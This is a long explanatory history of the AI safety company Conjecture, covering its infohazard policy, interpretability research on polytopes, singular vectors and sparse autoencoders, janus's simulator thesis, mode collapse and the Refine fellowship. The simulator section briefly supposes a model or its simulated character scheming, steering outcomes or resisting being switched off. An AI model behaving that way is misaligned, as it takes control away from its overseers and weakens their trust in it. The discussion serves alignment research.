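The exception for infohazards still mattered, because the critics later said that secrecy made Conjecture's new main plan, cognitive emulation, hard to assess. They suggested that if the details were too dangerous to publish, Conjecture could describe the plan to a small group of trusted outside researchers, which the policy already allowed. If two or three independent readers had said that the secret work existed and was promising, that would have eased much of the suspicion without revealing anything technical.

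### Whether rivals would find it anyway

If another laboratory is about to make the same discovery, secrecy gains very little time. The founders who came from EleutherAI knew this argument well, because EleutherAI had used it to defend releasing its models. In *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong discussion, readers of Beren's essay debated the argument using the examples of two inventions from Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm.

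The inventors of the transistor worried that a university laboratory would beat them to it, with good reason, since several groups were working on the same problem. By contrast, according to Claude Shannon's defenders in the discussion, nobody else was close to his theory of information. Shannon showed that any communication channel has a capacity measured in bits, and that a message can get through almost without error if its information content is below that capacity. Engineers had assumed that different kinds of message needed different equipment, and had not seen the general problem. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, produced the first efficient error-correcting code within a few years.

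A sceptic replied that such codes were of little use before digital computers, and that other engineers would soon have worked them out once computers existed. Both sides came close to agreeing that what matters is whether many people can already see the problem, since somebody else will probably solve it soon if they can.

How to train models faster is an obvious problem in AI, and large companies pay thousands of people to work on it. Most of Conjecture's examples of infohazards were therefore more like the transistor than like Shannon's theory. Keeping a training trick secret might delay its spread by months, but probably not by many years. The policy makes more sense for an unusual idea about how networks learn, which other laboratories might not think to look for.

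The objection can also be a reason to wait. If someone else will publish a result soon, a safety group can work on something else in the meantime. The delay then does little harm, and the group avoids any blame for speeding up AI development. But waiting doesn't work for a result that other alignment researchers need now.

### Who adopted the rules

Conjecture had published its policy partly to persuade others to do the same, hoping that organisations with similar rules could trust each other with sensitive work. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had already called for an AI infohazard policy in a September 2020 post, listed in LessWrong's index *Information hazards*, and she later gave feedback on Conjecture's draft.

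By November 2022, according to Leahy and his colleagues, many people had praised the policy, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. They knew of one that had done so privately. Some others already had their own restrictions. Anthropic, for example, weighed releases case by case and had a formal review for difficult ones, but it had not published its procedure in nearly as much detail as Conjecture.

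The clearest public endorsement came in April 2023 from Orthogonal, a new European nonprofit that planned to work on the mathematical theory of alignment. In its founding announcement, Tamsin Leake wrote that Conjecture's policy "offers a sensible precedent for handling matters of internal sharing". Orthogonal did not commit to the individual rules. It preferred to share work with outside readers through unlisted posts, which anyone with the link can open but don't appear in a forum's listings. This was looser than Conjecture's rules, which required a list of names for each secret project. There is no good evidence that any organisation has since adopted the whole policy.

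Conjecture later put a lightly revised version on its website as *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), still dated July 2022. It gives the line of succession after Leahy partly by job title, although the old list of names remains further down. Outsiders still have to approve publication, but the page no longer names any, where the original listed four possible reviewers. It also drops a promise to write better guidelines, after a trial of some months, for choosing a project's level.

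## Interpretability research: polytopes, singular vectors and sparse autoencoders

Despite its secrecy rules, Conjecture published three interpretability studies in the second half of 2022 on which parts of a neural network a person should examine to understand it. Single neurons had turned out to be a poor choice. Conjecture's researchers tried regions of a network's internal space, then directions in its weights, and finally long lists of features extracted with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders became one of the field's main tools, although studies from 2025 and 2026 have cast doubt on some of the evidence for them.

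### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, then passes the total through a simple function. A popular choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The outputs of a layer of neurons, called its activations, form a list of numbers that researchers often picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each neuron.

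An obvious way to understand a neuron is to find the inputs that make it respond most strongly. This works for some neurons, such as those in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) showed a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in a version of GPT-2 that responds to commas in lists and to words such as "small" and "tired". Someone who sees a polysemantic neuron respond can't tell which kind of input caused the response, so a list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how the network works.

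In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from Anthropic and Harvard, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as a text being in French, though they admit that the word is hard to define. A language model could use far more features than it has neurons. It can still store them if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap slightly. Representing more features than the network has dimensions is called superposition. Many features can fit because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The drawback is interference, in which the presence of one feature makes others seem faintly present too.

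Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also arise without it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that rotation alone can produce them. Two features might lie along perpendicular directions that are both diagonal to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron would then respond to both features, but the features would not overlap, so a researcher could separate them perfectly by rotating the axes.

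### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store three features: French text, dogs and football. The network can represent them as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, the next layer measures how far the stored arrow extends along that feature's direction. For arrows of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −½ at 120 degrees.

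If a text is in French and mentions neither dogs nor football, the stored arrow is simply the French one. The readings are 1 for French and −½ for dogs and football. A purely linear network would be stuck with the two false readings, but ReLU turns them into zeros, and the result is exactly right. Things go wrong when several features are present:

| Features present | Readings before ReLU (French, dogs, football) | Readings after ReLU |
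|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dogs | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When French and dogs occur together, each feature reads at half strength. When all three features occur, the arrows cancel out, and the result is the same as for a text with none of them. So the arrangement works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature occurs independently in 5 percent of texts, two or more coincide in about 0.7 percent of texts, compared with 50 percent if each occurs in half of all texts.

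Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network with two hidden dimensions five features of differing importance. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes these shapes by how much of a dimension each feature gets, which is two thirds in a triangle and two fifths in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to their toy networks, and said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones.

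### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues doubted that finding and labelling feature directions would be enough to understand a large model, even if it stores features as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. ReLU makes superposition workable, but it also means that a direction need not have a fixed meaning. In a purely linear classifier, scaling up the activations would not change the answer. When the researchers scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a picture of a cougar, keeping their direction the same, the network began to classify the picture as a cheetah. A direction seemed to keep its meaning only within certain limits, and the theory of features as directions gave no way to find those limits.

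They proposed studying regions instead, using a mathematical fact about ReLU networks that other researchers had worked out over the previous decade. A network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two neurons is enough to show it:

- Neuron A computes ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1).
- Neuron B computes ReLU(*x* − *y*).
- The output is A + 2B.

Neuron A is on when *x* + *y* is greater than 1, and neuron B is on when *x* is greater than *y*. Each condition draws a straight line across the plane of possible inputs, and the two lines divide the plane into four regions:

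| Neurons that are on | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 00 | 0 |
| A | 10 | *x* + *y* − 1 |
| B | 01 | 2*x* − 2*y* |
| A and B | 11 | 3*x* − *y* − 1 |

Within each region the output is an affine function of the inputs, which means that the network multiplies each input by a fixed number, adds the results and adds a constant. One line of arithmetic can therefore replace the whole network for any input in a known region. The example also shows why the length of the input vector matters. If *x* is 0.4 and *y* is 0.2, only neuron B is on, and the output is 0.4. Making both inputs five times as large leaves the vector's direction unchanged but turns on neuron A as well, and the output rises tenfold to 4.

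The same is true of any ReLU network, but with more inputs the regions become many-sided shapes called polytopes, often in thousands of dimensions. Later layers add borders that bend where they meet those from earlier layers, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues identified each region by its spline code, a string with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The codes of regions that share a border differ in only one digit, so the network usually applies similar arithmetic in both. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby regions where the network transforms inputs in much the same way.

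The researchers drew three predictions from this idea and tested them on InceptionV1 and GPT-2. One was that small regions would have a single meaning even where neurons had several. They used a standard clustering program to group nearby activations, then looked at the examples in each group. Most groups had one clear theme, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1 or DNA sequences in GPT-2. Grouping the spline codes also worked, even though a code records only which neurons are on, not how strongly they respond. One group contained "http" and "https", and another contained different words for the patients in medical trials.

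However, this is weak evidence for polytopes. As the researchers noted, networks treat very similar activations in similar ways, so small enough regions should have a single meaning on almost any theory. They also extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2, and most of these also had a single meaning each, as expected if networks represent features as directions.

The evidence was better for their prediction that borders would be denser between inputs with different meanings. They measured the density between two images by counting the digits that differed in the images' spline codes and dividing by the distance between the activations. In the trained classifier, borders were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. An untrained network did not show this pattern. The difference was small but much too consistent to be chance, and it grew towards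 the output, where layers represent whole objects more than lines and curves.

They also predicted that when they shortened or lengthened an activation, the network would change its answer where the activation crossed many borders. This was only partly right. They found a dense shell of borders about halfway between the original activation and zero, which suggests that an activation's meaning changes if it is shortened too far. But when they lengthened activations, the answers kept changing in places with few borders, so the polytope lens didn't explain cases like the cougar, which were part of the reason for proposing it.

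Black and colleagues weren't sure the gains were worth the added complexity. There were far too many regions to study one at a time, and clustering gave each input only one label, so a picture of a dog on a beach might need its own label, separate from "dog" and "beach". The theory also fitted image classifiers better than language models. Most language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so the borders between regions are less sharp, and nobody had worked out how to handle attention, which language models use to combine information from different words.

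The researchers also warned that, even with a complete list of features, people would struggle to predict which neurons would switch on without doing the calculation, because each combination of features would interfere in its own way. This warning applied to later work too.

### Singular vectors

Later in 2022, Black and Beren Millidge returned to studying directions, looking for them in the model's weights, which stay the same whatever text the model reads. When a reader asked how this fitted with the polytope lens, the researchers replied that it didn't, and that they were trying several approaches because they didn't know which was right.

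The weights of a layer form a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, breaks any matrix *M* into three parts:

*M* = *U S V*ᵀ

*Six and a half intuitions for SVD* gives the standard definition, in which the columns of *U* and *V* are perpendicular arrows of length 1, called singular vectors. The middle part, *S*, holds non-negative numbers called singular values. Together they describe the matrix as a sum of steps. Each step measures how far the input extends along one column of *V*, multiplies that amount by a singular value, and writes the result along the matching column of *U*. If a singular value is 3, an input along that column of *V* comes out three times as long. So the vectors with the largest singular values show where the matrix has the greatest effect.

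Millidge and Black interpreted these vectors using the model's vocabulary. For each position in the text, a GPT model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. At the end, the model uses this list to score each of about 50,000 tokens. For many weight matrices, each vector in one set of singular vectors has as many numbers as this list, so the researchers could use it to score the tokens in the same way and look at those that scored highest.

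They focused on GPT-2 medium, which has about 300 million parameters and 24 layers. Many of the token lists had an obvious theme. In one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, the lists covered writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another, a single direction had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Token lists produced from random matrices had no themes.

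The researchers had no correct answers to check the lists against, so they judged them by eye. They read the lists for 40 directions from each of the model's 24 feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The 960 lists took about six hours. A direction passed if roughly 70 to 80 percent of its top tokens fitted one theme, and failed if it clearly mixed several. Most directions failed in the earliest layers, and most passed in the later ones, especially from about layer 15 to layer 22.

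Millidge and Black then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions in the feed-forward layers of three sizes of GPT-2. They used one prompt to get a theme and another to check whether it fitted. GPT-3 found themes in about 70 to 80 percent of the directions, and the share often rose from 40 or 50 percent in early layers to 80 or 90 percent in late ones.

These figures are rough because GPT-3 tended to produce themes even for meaningless lists, and its answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. One example in the checking prompt even marked as correct the answer that a list including "balloon", "flying" and "Wings" had no shared meaning. When the researchers inspected the directions by hand, they found those with smaller singular values harder to interpret, but GPT-3's labels showed no such decline.

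A reader made the more basic objection that readable lists of words don't show that the model uses the themes, because such lists can come from simple statistics about which words occur together. An old technique for searching documents also produces lists of related words, by applying the same decomposition to a table of how often each word appears in each document.

Changing a direction and seeing what happens is more informative. Millidge and Black deleted the fire direction from its attention head by subtracting that one step from the sum, then gave the model a prompt that called for the word "fire". The probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted other directions, and it rose when they deleted an ice direction. But deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many layers did similar work.

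If two singular values are almost equal, a tiny change in the matrix can mix their vectors, so the exact directions SVD finds are partly arbitrary. The researchers thought the values in their example were far enough apart to avoid this. TransformerLens makes the method available to others through *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, and the tool's demonstration includes a warning about inconsistent results on different machines.

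Superposition is a bigger problem because SVD can't find more directions than the matrix has dimensions, and the directions it finds are always perpendicular. In the plane with French, dogs and football, it could return at most two directions, so it would miss at least one feature. For an attention head in GPT-2 medium, the limit is 64 directions.

Other researchers have continued to use singular vectors. *Beyond Components*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, used them to separate several computations within one attention head. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposed them as an alternative to sparse autoencoders that takes less compute because it needs no extra training. However, *Small Singular Values Matter*, also from NeurIPS 2025, found signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the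 largest. Reading only the top vectors, as Millidge and Black did, will miss whatever the model has stored in the smallest ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a reader pointed out that SVD couldn't recover overlapping features, the researchers replied that they were already working on a method that might. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge published it in December 2022 in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which they presented as an interim report.

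The method depends on features being sparse. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to copy another network's activations by way of a wide middle layer. It first turns the activations *x* into a longer list of coefficients *c*, one for each feature it might find:

*c* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

It then rebuilds the activations as *Dc*. Each column of *D* is a direction, and the coefficients determine how much of each direction to add. The columns together are called the dictionary. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to make this loss as small as possible:

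loss = ‖*x* − *Dc*‖² + *α*(|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which favours descriptions that use few features, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Conjecture's researchers kept every column of *D* at length 1. Otherwise, training could have reduced the penalty without changing the copy, by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the columns.

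The three arrows in the plane show why the penalty helps. They add up to zero, so French plus dogs is the same arrow as twice French plus twice dogs plus football. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but the coefficients add up to 2 in the true one and 5 in the other, so the true one has the smaller penalty. A search for the description with the lowest combined error and penalty would recover French and dogs at almost full strength, whereas the simple readout halved them. An autoencoder computes its coefficients in one step instead of searching, so it can only approximate this result.

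According to Shi and colleagues, the theory also supports searching for sparse descriptions. For a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of active features. With a suitable search, the width only needs to grow roughly in proportion to that number.

The penalty can also make the autoencoder underestimate a feature. A reader of the interim report gave an example in which the true value is 2, the autoencoder's estimate is *c*, and the loss is (2 − *c*)² + *c*. The loss is smallest when *c* is 1.5. Sharkey expected the autoencoder to underestimate features systematically.

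### The test on artificial data

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge first tested the method on data they had made themselves. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the features. For each data point, they switched on an average of about five features, gave each a random strength and added the scaled directions together. For realism, they made some features more common than others and some pairs more likely to appear together. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), a guide to the interim report, gives the number of data points as about 15 million.

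They measured success by mean max cosine similarity. For each true feature, they found the dictionary entry closest to it in direction and took the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then averaged these cosines over all the true features. The order of the dictionary and any unmatched entries don't affect the score, so a dictionary could score well and still contain duplicates or junk.

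When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoders copied the data well but found the wrong directions. With *α* between about 0.03 and 0.3, they recovered nearly all the true features. The dictionary needed at least as many entries as there were features, but having up to eight times as many reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, although mathematicians had already proved that a penalty of this kind can recover sparse combinations.

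Larger dictionaries seemed to need a larger *α*, probably in part because of a mistake. Sharkey later wrote that he had divided the penalty by the number of dictionary entries, which weakened it as the dictionary grew.

### A weaker result on a language model

To use the method on a real model, the researchers had to choose *α* and the size of the dictionary without knowing the true features. They suggested three signs of a good choice:

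- If the dictionary is slightly too large, some entries should never activate.
- Near the right *α*, the loss should stay almost flat as *α* changes.
- Dictionaries of different sizes should find the same features, since there are many ways to be wrong but only one way to be right.

The guide to the interim report questioned the last of these. In the artificial data, a dictionary with only half as many entries as there were true features seemed to agree most with larger dictionaries. The guide suggested that this dictionary may have learned the most common features correctly and left out the rest. If so, two dictionaries can agree even when one is badly incomplete.

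The team then trained autoencoders on activations from its own language model, which had six layers and 31 million parameters. The results differed considerably from those on artificial data. Even the largest dictionaries had no unused entries, which implied more than 100,000 features in a model whose residual stream had only 256 dimensions. The loss suggested a smaller number, perhaps around 32,000, but not clearly. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned different features. The researchers could not tell whether they had found the model's real features or even chosen suitable settings.

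Sharkey later strongly suspected that they had not trained these autoencoders for long enough. He also regretted publishing the figure of 100,000, because many readers took it more seriously than the warnings around it. The figure had also influenced the interim report's conclusions. If it was right, extracting the features of a very large model might take more compute than training the model, so the team became more interested in building models without superposition. Some researchers are still pursuing a similar idea. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, from 2026, studies models in which most weights are zero, to find out whether people can understand the remaining weights individually.

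In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported better results from a much smaller language model, whose residual stream had 16 dimensions. The results, from work done mainly in January and February 2023, looked much more like those on artificial data. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, which accompanied the slides in April, very tentatively estimated that a layer with 64 neurons held 512 to 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label, including one that responded to the full stop after "Mr".

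### How others took up the method in 2023

By June 2023 all three researchers had left Conjecture, which had turned to cognitive emulation. The company had kept its code proprietary, so others had to write their own. *Replication: Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reproduced the result on artificial data and released code that anyone could use. It also mentioned replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

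Sharkey supervised the most direct successor, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in September 2023 and applied the method to real language models. In automatic scoring, the features were on average easier to interpret than neurons or the directions that other matrix methods produced. The researchers could also identify more precisely which features a model used for a particular task.

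Anthropic published a similar study soon afterwards. Its researchers studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and tried dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 entries. They trained the autoencoders on 8 billion data points, more than 500 times as many as Conjecture had used. Anthropic's results were much more convincing than Conjecture's language-model results, which fits Sharkey's suspicion that his autoencoders had needed more training.

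Anthropic would probably have reached similar results without Conjecture. When the interim report came out, an Anthropic researcher commented that the company had recently been working on very similar things, and Anthropic's paper described the earlier reports as independent investigations. Sharkey himself estimated that Conjecture's report had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months.

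He still thought the outcome partly vindicated Conjecture's then-current policy of publishing quick, rough results, because two teams had been able to develop the method in parallel. That is fair, but the policy would have helped others more if Conjecture had also released the code.

### Doubts and successors in 2025 and 2026

Sparse autoencoders were a standard interpretability tool by 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied them to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The autoencoders did about as well on the usual quality measures as they did on trained models, across model sizes and layers. A good score therefore isn't enough to show that a model has learned a feature. The features in trained models may still be real, since even a random network passes on some of the patterns in the text it receives.

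Shi and colleagues reported in 2026 that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several measures. This failure would have been obvious in Conjecture's artificial test, where researchers could compare each direction with the true one. On real models, researchers have to use indirect tests, such as whether a description of a feature in words predicts when it will be active. A feature can pass that test even if the model never uses it.

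Sharkey had raised some of these problems when he looked back on the interim report. He thought sparse autoencoders found directions that were easy to separate, but probably not the ones most relevant to how the network works. He also expected the features to be too fine-grained, and Shi and colleagues confirm that autoencoders can split one feature of the network into several entries. A list of features also does not explain how they interact, and Black and colleagues had given a similar warning in their work on polytopes.

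Newer methods are designed to describe what a network does as well as what it stores. A transcoder learns to predict the output of part of a network from that part's input using sparse features, so its dictionary describes a computation. Parameter decomposition splits the trained weights into components, which is closer to what Millidge and Black tried with singular vectors.

Shi and colleagues grade the evidence from all these methods on one scale. The weakest claim is that some property is present in the activations, and the strongest is an explanation of how the network computes its output. The stronger claims require researchers to change a feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. By that standard, Millidge and Black's best evidence was their experiment deleting the fire direction, although their long lists of readable tokens were more striking. Sparse autoencoders have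 passed such tests in some cases, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the features these autoencoders find can help people detect particular concepts in a model and change its behaviour.

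## Language models as simulators, and the change of course

Conjecture announced three lines of research in 2022. One team worked on interpretability, a second studied the text that language models write, and Adam Shimi looked for people with new ideas about alignment. By November the company's leaders thought all this work was moving too slowly, and they soon stopped relying on interpretability to make AGI safe.

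### The simulator thesis

People who worried about AGI in the 2010s argued mostly about three designs, which Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* explains using global warming. An agent would set about stopping it without further instructions. A genie would carry out one order, such as sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and an oracle would only answer questions about what to do. Some writers added a fourth design, the tool, which does one particular job, as Google Maps does. In Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), a researcher using the name janus argued that GPT models were none of these. (Outside critics later said that two people shared the name.)

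The argument is that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, was trained on physics lectures, advertisements, lies and quarrels in novels, and to predict them all well it has to continue each as its writer would, mistakes included. It will therefore give a false answer wherever the writer probably would have, so it isn't an oracle. It can imitate following orders or doing a particular job, but it can imitate other things too, and no single goal accounts for everything it writes.

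A program generates text by picking one of the model's likely next tokens, adding it to the text and running the model again. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, and the text to a world that changes according to those laws. Janus called the model a simulator, and the characters and processes in the text simulacra. Janus thought it was a mistake to judge a model by one of its characters, just as it would be to judge the laws of physics by a student's exam result.

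The post's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill at pursuing them, up to the limit of the model's own ability. A better predictor can therefore simulate both honest and scheming characters more convincingly, but is not necessarily more honest or more scheming itself.

### One question and two characters

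Suppose a prompt contains the opening of a radio script in which a listener asks a family doctor and a man who sells herbal remedies whether antibiotics will cure her cold. The model writes the doctor's reply, which is that viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Using the same weights, it then writes the salesman's reply, which is that his tincture will clear up the cold by Friday.

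On janus's view, each line is simply what such a person would probably say. An oracle would have corrected the salesman, and an agent would have kept trying to inform the listener or sell her something even when the script moved on to the traffic news. If the salesman had been the only guest, someone testing the model might have concluded that it lacked correct information about what antibiotics do. Janus thought researchers had underrated GPT-3 because of this kind of mistake.

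One could still call the model an agent whose one constant goal is to predict text, and say that it plays every part to serve that goal. Janus replied that such an agent would have a reason to make its own task easier, perhaps by having both guests repeat the same sentence, and to resist being switched off. But basic training only scores the model's predictions of text that already exists. Nothing the model writes has consequences for it during this training, so it isn't rewarded for steering the text.

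This is the most hopeful part of the thesis, because people usually fear a system that resists shutdown to protect its goal. But a simulated character can have such a goal. If the model's output controls a bank account, it makes little difference whether the model or a character is scheming. Janus accepted that actions are what matter in the end.

### How well the thesis held up

*Simulators* also claimed that a predictor can become more capable than anyone whose behaviour it learned from. Its main example was the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions instead of words. According to the essay, this model had matched the best methods after learning only from random behaviour. A reader who had run such tests on simulated robots pointed out that with random data alone, the model had reached 4 percent of the performance it reached with expert data.

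Yudkowsky offered a better argument for the same conclusion. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the list could start with the primes and multiply them. A model that reads the large number first has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder. No model is likely to manage this for very large primes, but the example shows that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

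One reviewer on LessWrong thought Yudkowsky's argument refuted the main thesis of *Simulators*. A defender answered that the simulation takes place in the text, and that the thesis doesn't require the network to contain a working model of the writer, or of the Earth, that it runs forward to get the next word. This seems right, but it makes the thesis more modest, since it then implies little about how the network arrives at its predictions. Janus later said that the post mostly made obvious and uncontroversial points and gave people words for them.

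The anonymous critics of 2023 found the idea helpful, especially for newcomers, but thought most people working on language model alignment already thought this way. They objected more to a speculation they found in the post, that a model playing a superintelligent AI would be superintelligent. This speculation goes beyond the prediction orthogonality thesis, under which no character can be more capable than the model.

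### What reinforcement learning changes

The simulator thesis is about base models, but companies usually train their chatbots further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second network learns to predict those ratings, and the model is then adjusted so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Because this training scores text the model itself writes, janus's reason for expecting no steering no longer applies.

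Whether the model still behaves like a simulator depends partly on how hard the training pushes. Developers often include a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / *β*)

Suppose a base model is equally likely to answer the listener like the doctor or like the salesman, and the doctor's answer earns one point more. If *β* is 1, training makes the doctor's answer about 2.7 times as likely as the salesman's, so it appears 73 percent of the time. Training has changed how often each character turns up, but both are still available. If *β* is 0.1, the odds in favor of the doctor's answer are about 22,000 to 1, and if *β* is 0.001, the first number in those odds has 435 digits.

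Janus told a reader that OpenAI and Anthropic used very small penalties, and gave 0.001 as Anthropic's figure. Developers stop training long before the model reaches this ideal, so the formula can't predict exactly what a real chatbot will do. But it shows how a small preference among raters could remove nearly all of a base model's variety.

### Mysteries of mode collapse

Janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which Conjecture published on 8 November 2022, describes a loss of variety in a language model's answers. The term "mode collapse" comes from image generators that end up producing only a few kinds of picture. Janus compared davinci, a GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked whether bugs are real, davinci's answers varied widely. Text-davinci-002 kept replying, in almost the same words, that there was no single answer,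 and it often gave its next token a probability above 99 percent.

When prompted for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put much more probability on 97 than on any other number. Other prompts changed which number was most likely, but one usually still stood out, with a probability between about 10 and 70 percent. Even when the prompt described a roll of a fair die, the highest number was the most likely answer. When janus had the model imitate a Python program, it spread its probability much more evenly, so it had not entirely lost the ability to vary its answers.

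Some people suggested turning up the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. It raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Janus tried a temperature of 1.4, which made little difference, and 1.9, which soon produced nonsense. A made-up case shows why this can happen. Suppose the model gives 99 percent to its favourite token and just under 1 percent to a sensible alternative, while 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.005 percent:

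| Temperature | Favourite token | Sensible alternative | All nonsensical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1.4 | 94.7% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 1.9 | 49.7% | 4.4% | 45.8% |

The nonsense gains far more than the sensible alternative, simply because there is so much of it.

Janus also found that text-davinci-002 tended to return to the same ending, which janus called an attractor. When janus rewrote part of an answer about bugs, the new text would fit the change for a while and then again conclude that each person must decide. Paul Christiano had told janus of an extreme case at OpenAI, where a team had overtrained a model to write positive text. Whatever story it began with, the model ended up describing a wedding party. Once, when the story didn't lead there naturally, it inserted a section break and started a new story about a wedding.

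This behaviour looked more like an agent pursuing a goal than a simulator, though janus didn't claim to know what the resemblance meant. Some of the narrowing was probably deliberate. As one reader pointed out, a model that gives a claim an 80 percent probability should answer "probably" every time, whereas a simulator might answer yes four times out of five and no the other time.

Janus blamed RLHF and named it in the original title. Eleven days later janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the model to imitate answers written by people and model-generated answers that human raters had given top marks. Janus had discussed the supposed effects of RLHF with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had pointed out the mistake.

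The observations were still valid, but they were now evidence about a different training method. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, published in March 2023, reported early experiments in which text-davinci-002 collapsed more than models trained with RLHF. In some cases, RLHF models gave more varied output than base models. These results don't rule out RLHF as a cause, since the model that kept writing about weddings had been trained with a reward. Most likely, several kinds of further training can cause mode collapse, and much depends on how far developers take them.

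The term "mode collapse" stayed in use after its original explanation was dropped. *Generative AI mode collapse* uses it for any loss of variety after such training, including the samey prose that people call "ChatGPTese".

### Refine

Shimi thought the alignment field had too few independent theorists and that they were too alike. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he blamed this partly on the belief that newcomers must first master advanced mathematics, philosophy or machine learning. Those who started anyway got almost no feedback, because it came mainly from asking other researchers, and newcomers usually didn't know any.

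Refine, his attempt to fix this, was a three-month, fully paid fellowship in London for people who wanted to develop their own approach to alignment and find funding for it. Its five participants read and discussed Shimi's ideas about how science makes progress, then wrote up their own ideas on set days and got comments on them. The posts collected in LessWrong's *Refine* include one by Paul Bricman on testing alignment proposals against different risk scenarios, and one by the participant zeshen on treating AI safety as an ordinary engineering safety problem.

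Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically different research plans, but in *What I Learned Running Refine* Shimi judged that none of the five participants had become one. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to existing approaches. One was still working out a plan, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before starting. But the group had written about 25 posts, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

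Shimi blamed himself for not pursuing the goal consistently enough. He had advertised on websites and chat servers popular with effective altruists and rationalists, where he was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have begun with a survey of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in alignment theories. But three months is a short time to produce an original research plan, and with five people and no comparison group, the score can't show whether a better version would have worked.

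Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of training new researchers in the hope that they would work out how to solve alignment, because it passed the hardest questions on to someone else, which made sense only if there was plenty of time. Other programmes were training newcomers by then, and he preferred to work on those questions himself and did not plan a second group.

### The verdict after eight months

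The day before Shimi's post-mortem appeared, Leahy, Black, Alfour and their colleague Chris Scammell published the retrospective in which they admitted how little progress the company had made in reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Conjecture judged its interpretability work by whether a result let researchers do something new with a network. By that standard, the polytope work had negligible practical use so far. *Simulators* had been popular, but it had taken months and hadn't helped experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about GPT models. Shimi's team had explained why alignment was hard without making it easier. Conjecture said its software for running and studying large models was as good as that of many large industry laboratories, but was only a means to an end.

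They thought they had spent too long polishing their work, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. The anonymous critics disagreed because they found many of the posts hard to follow. Both could be right, since months of rewriting don't necessarily make an argument clearer.

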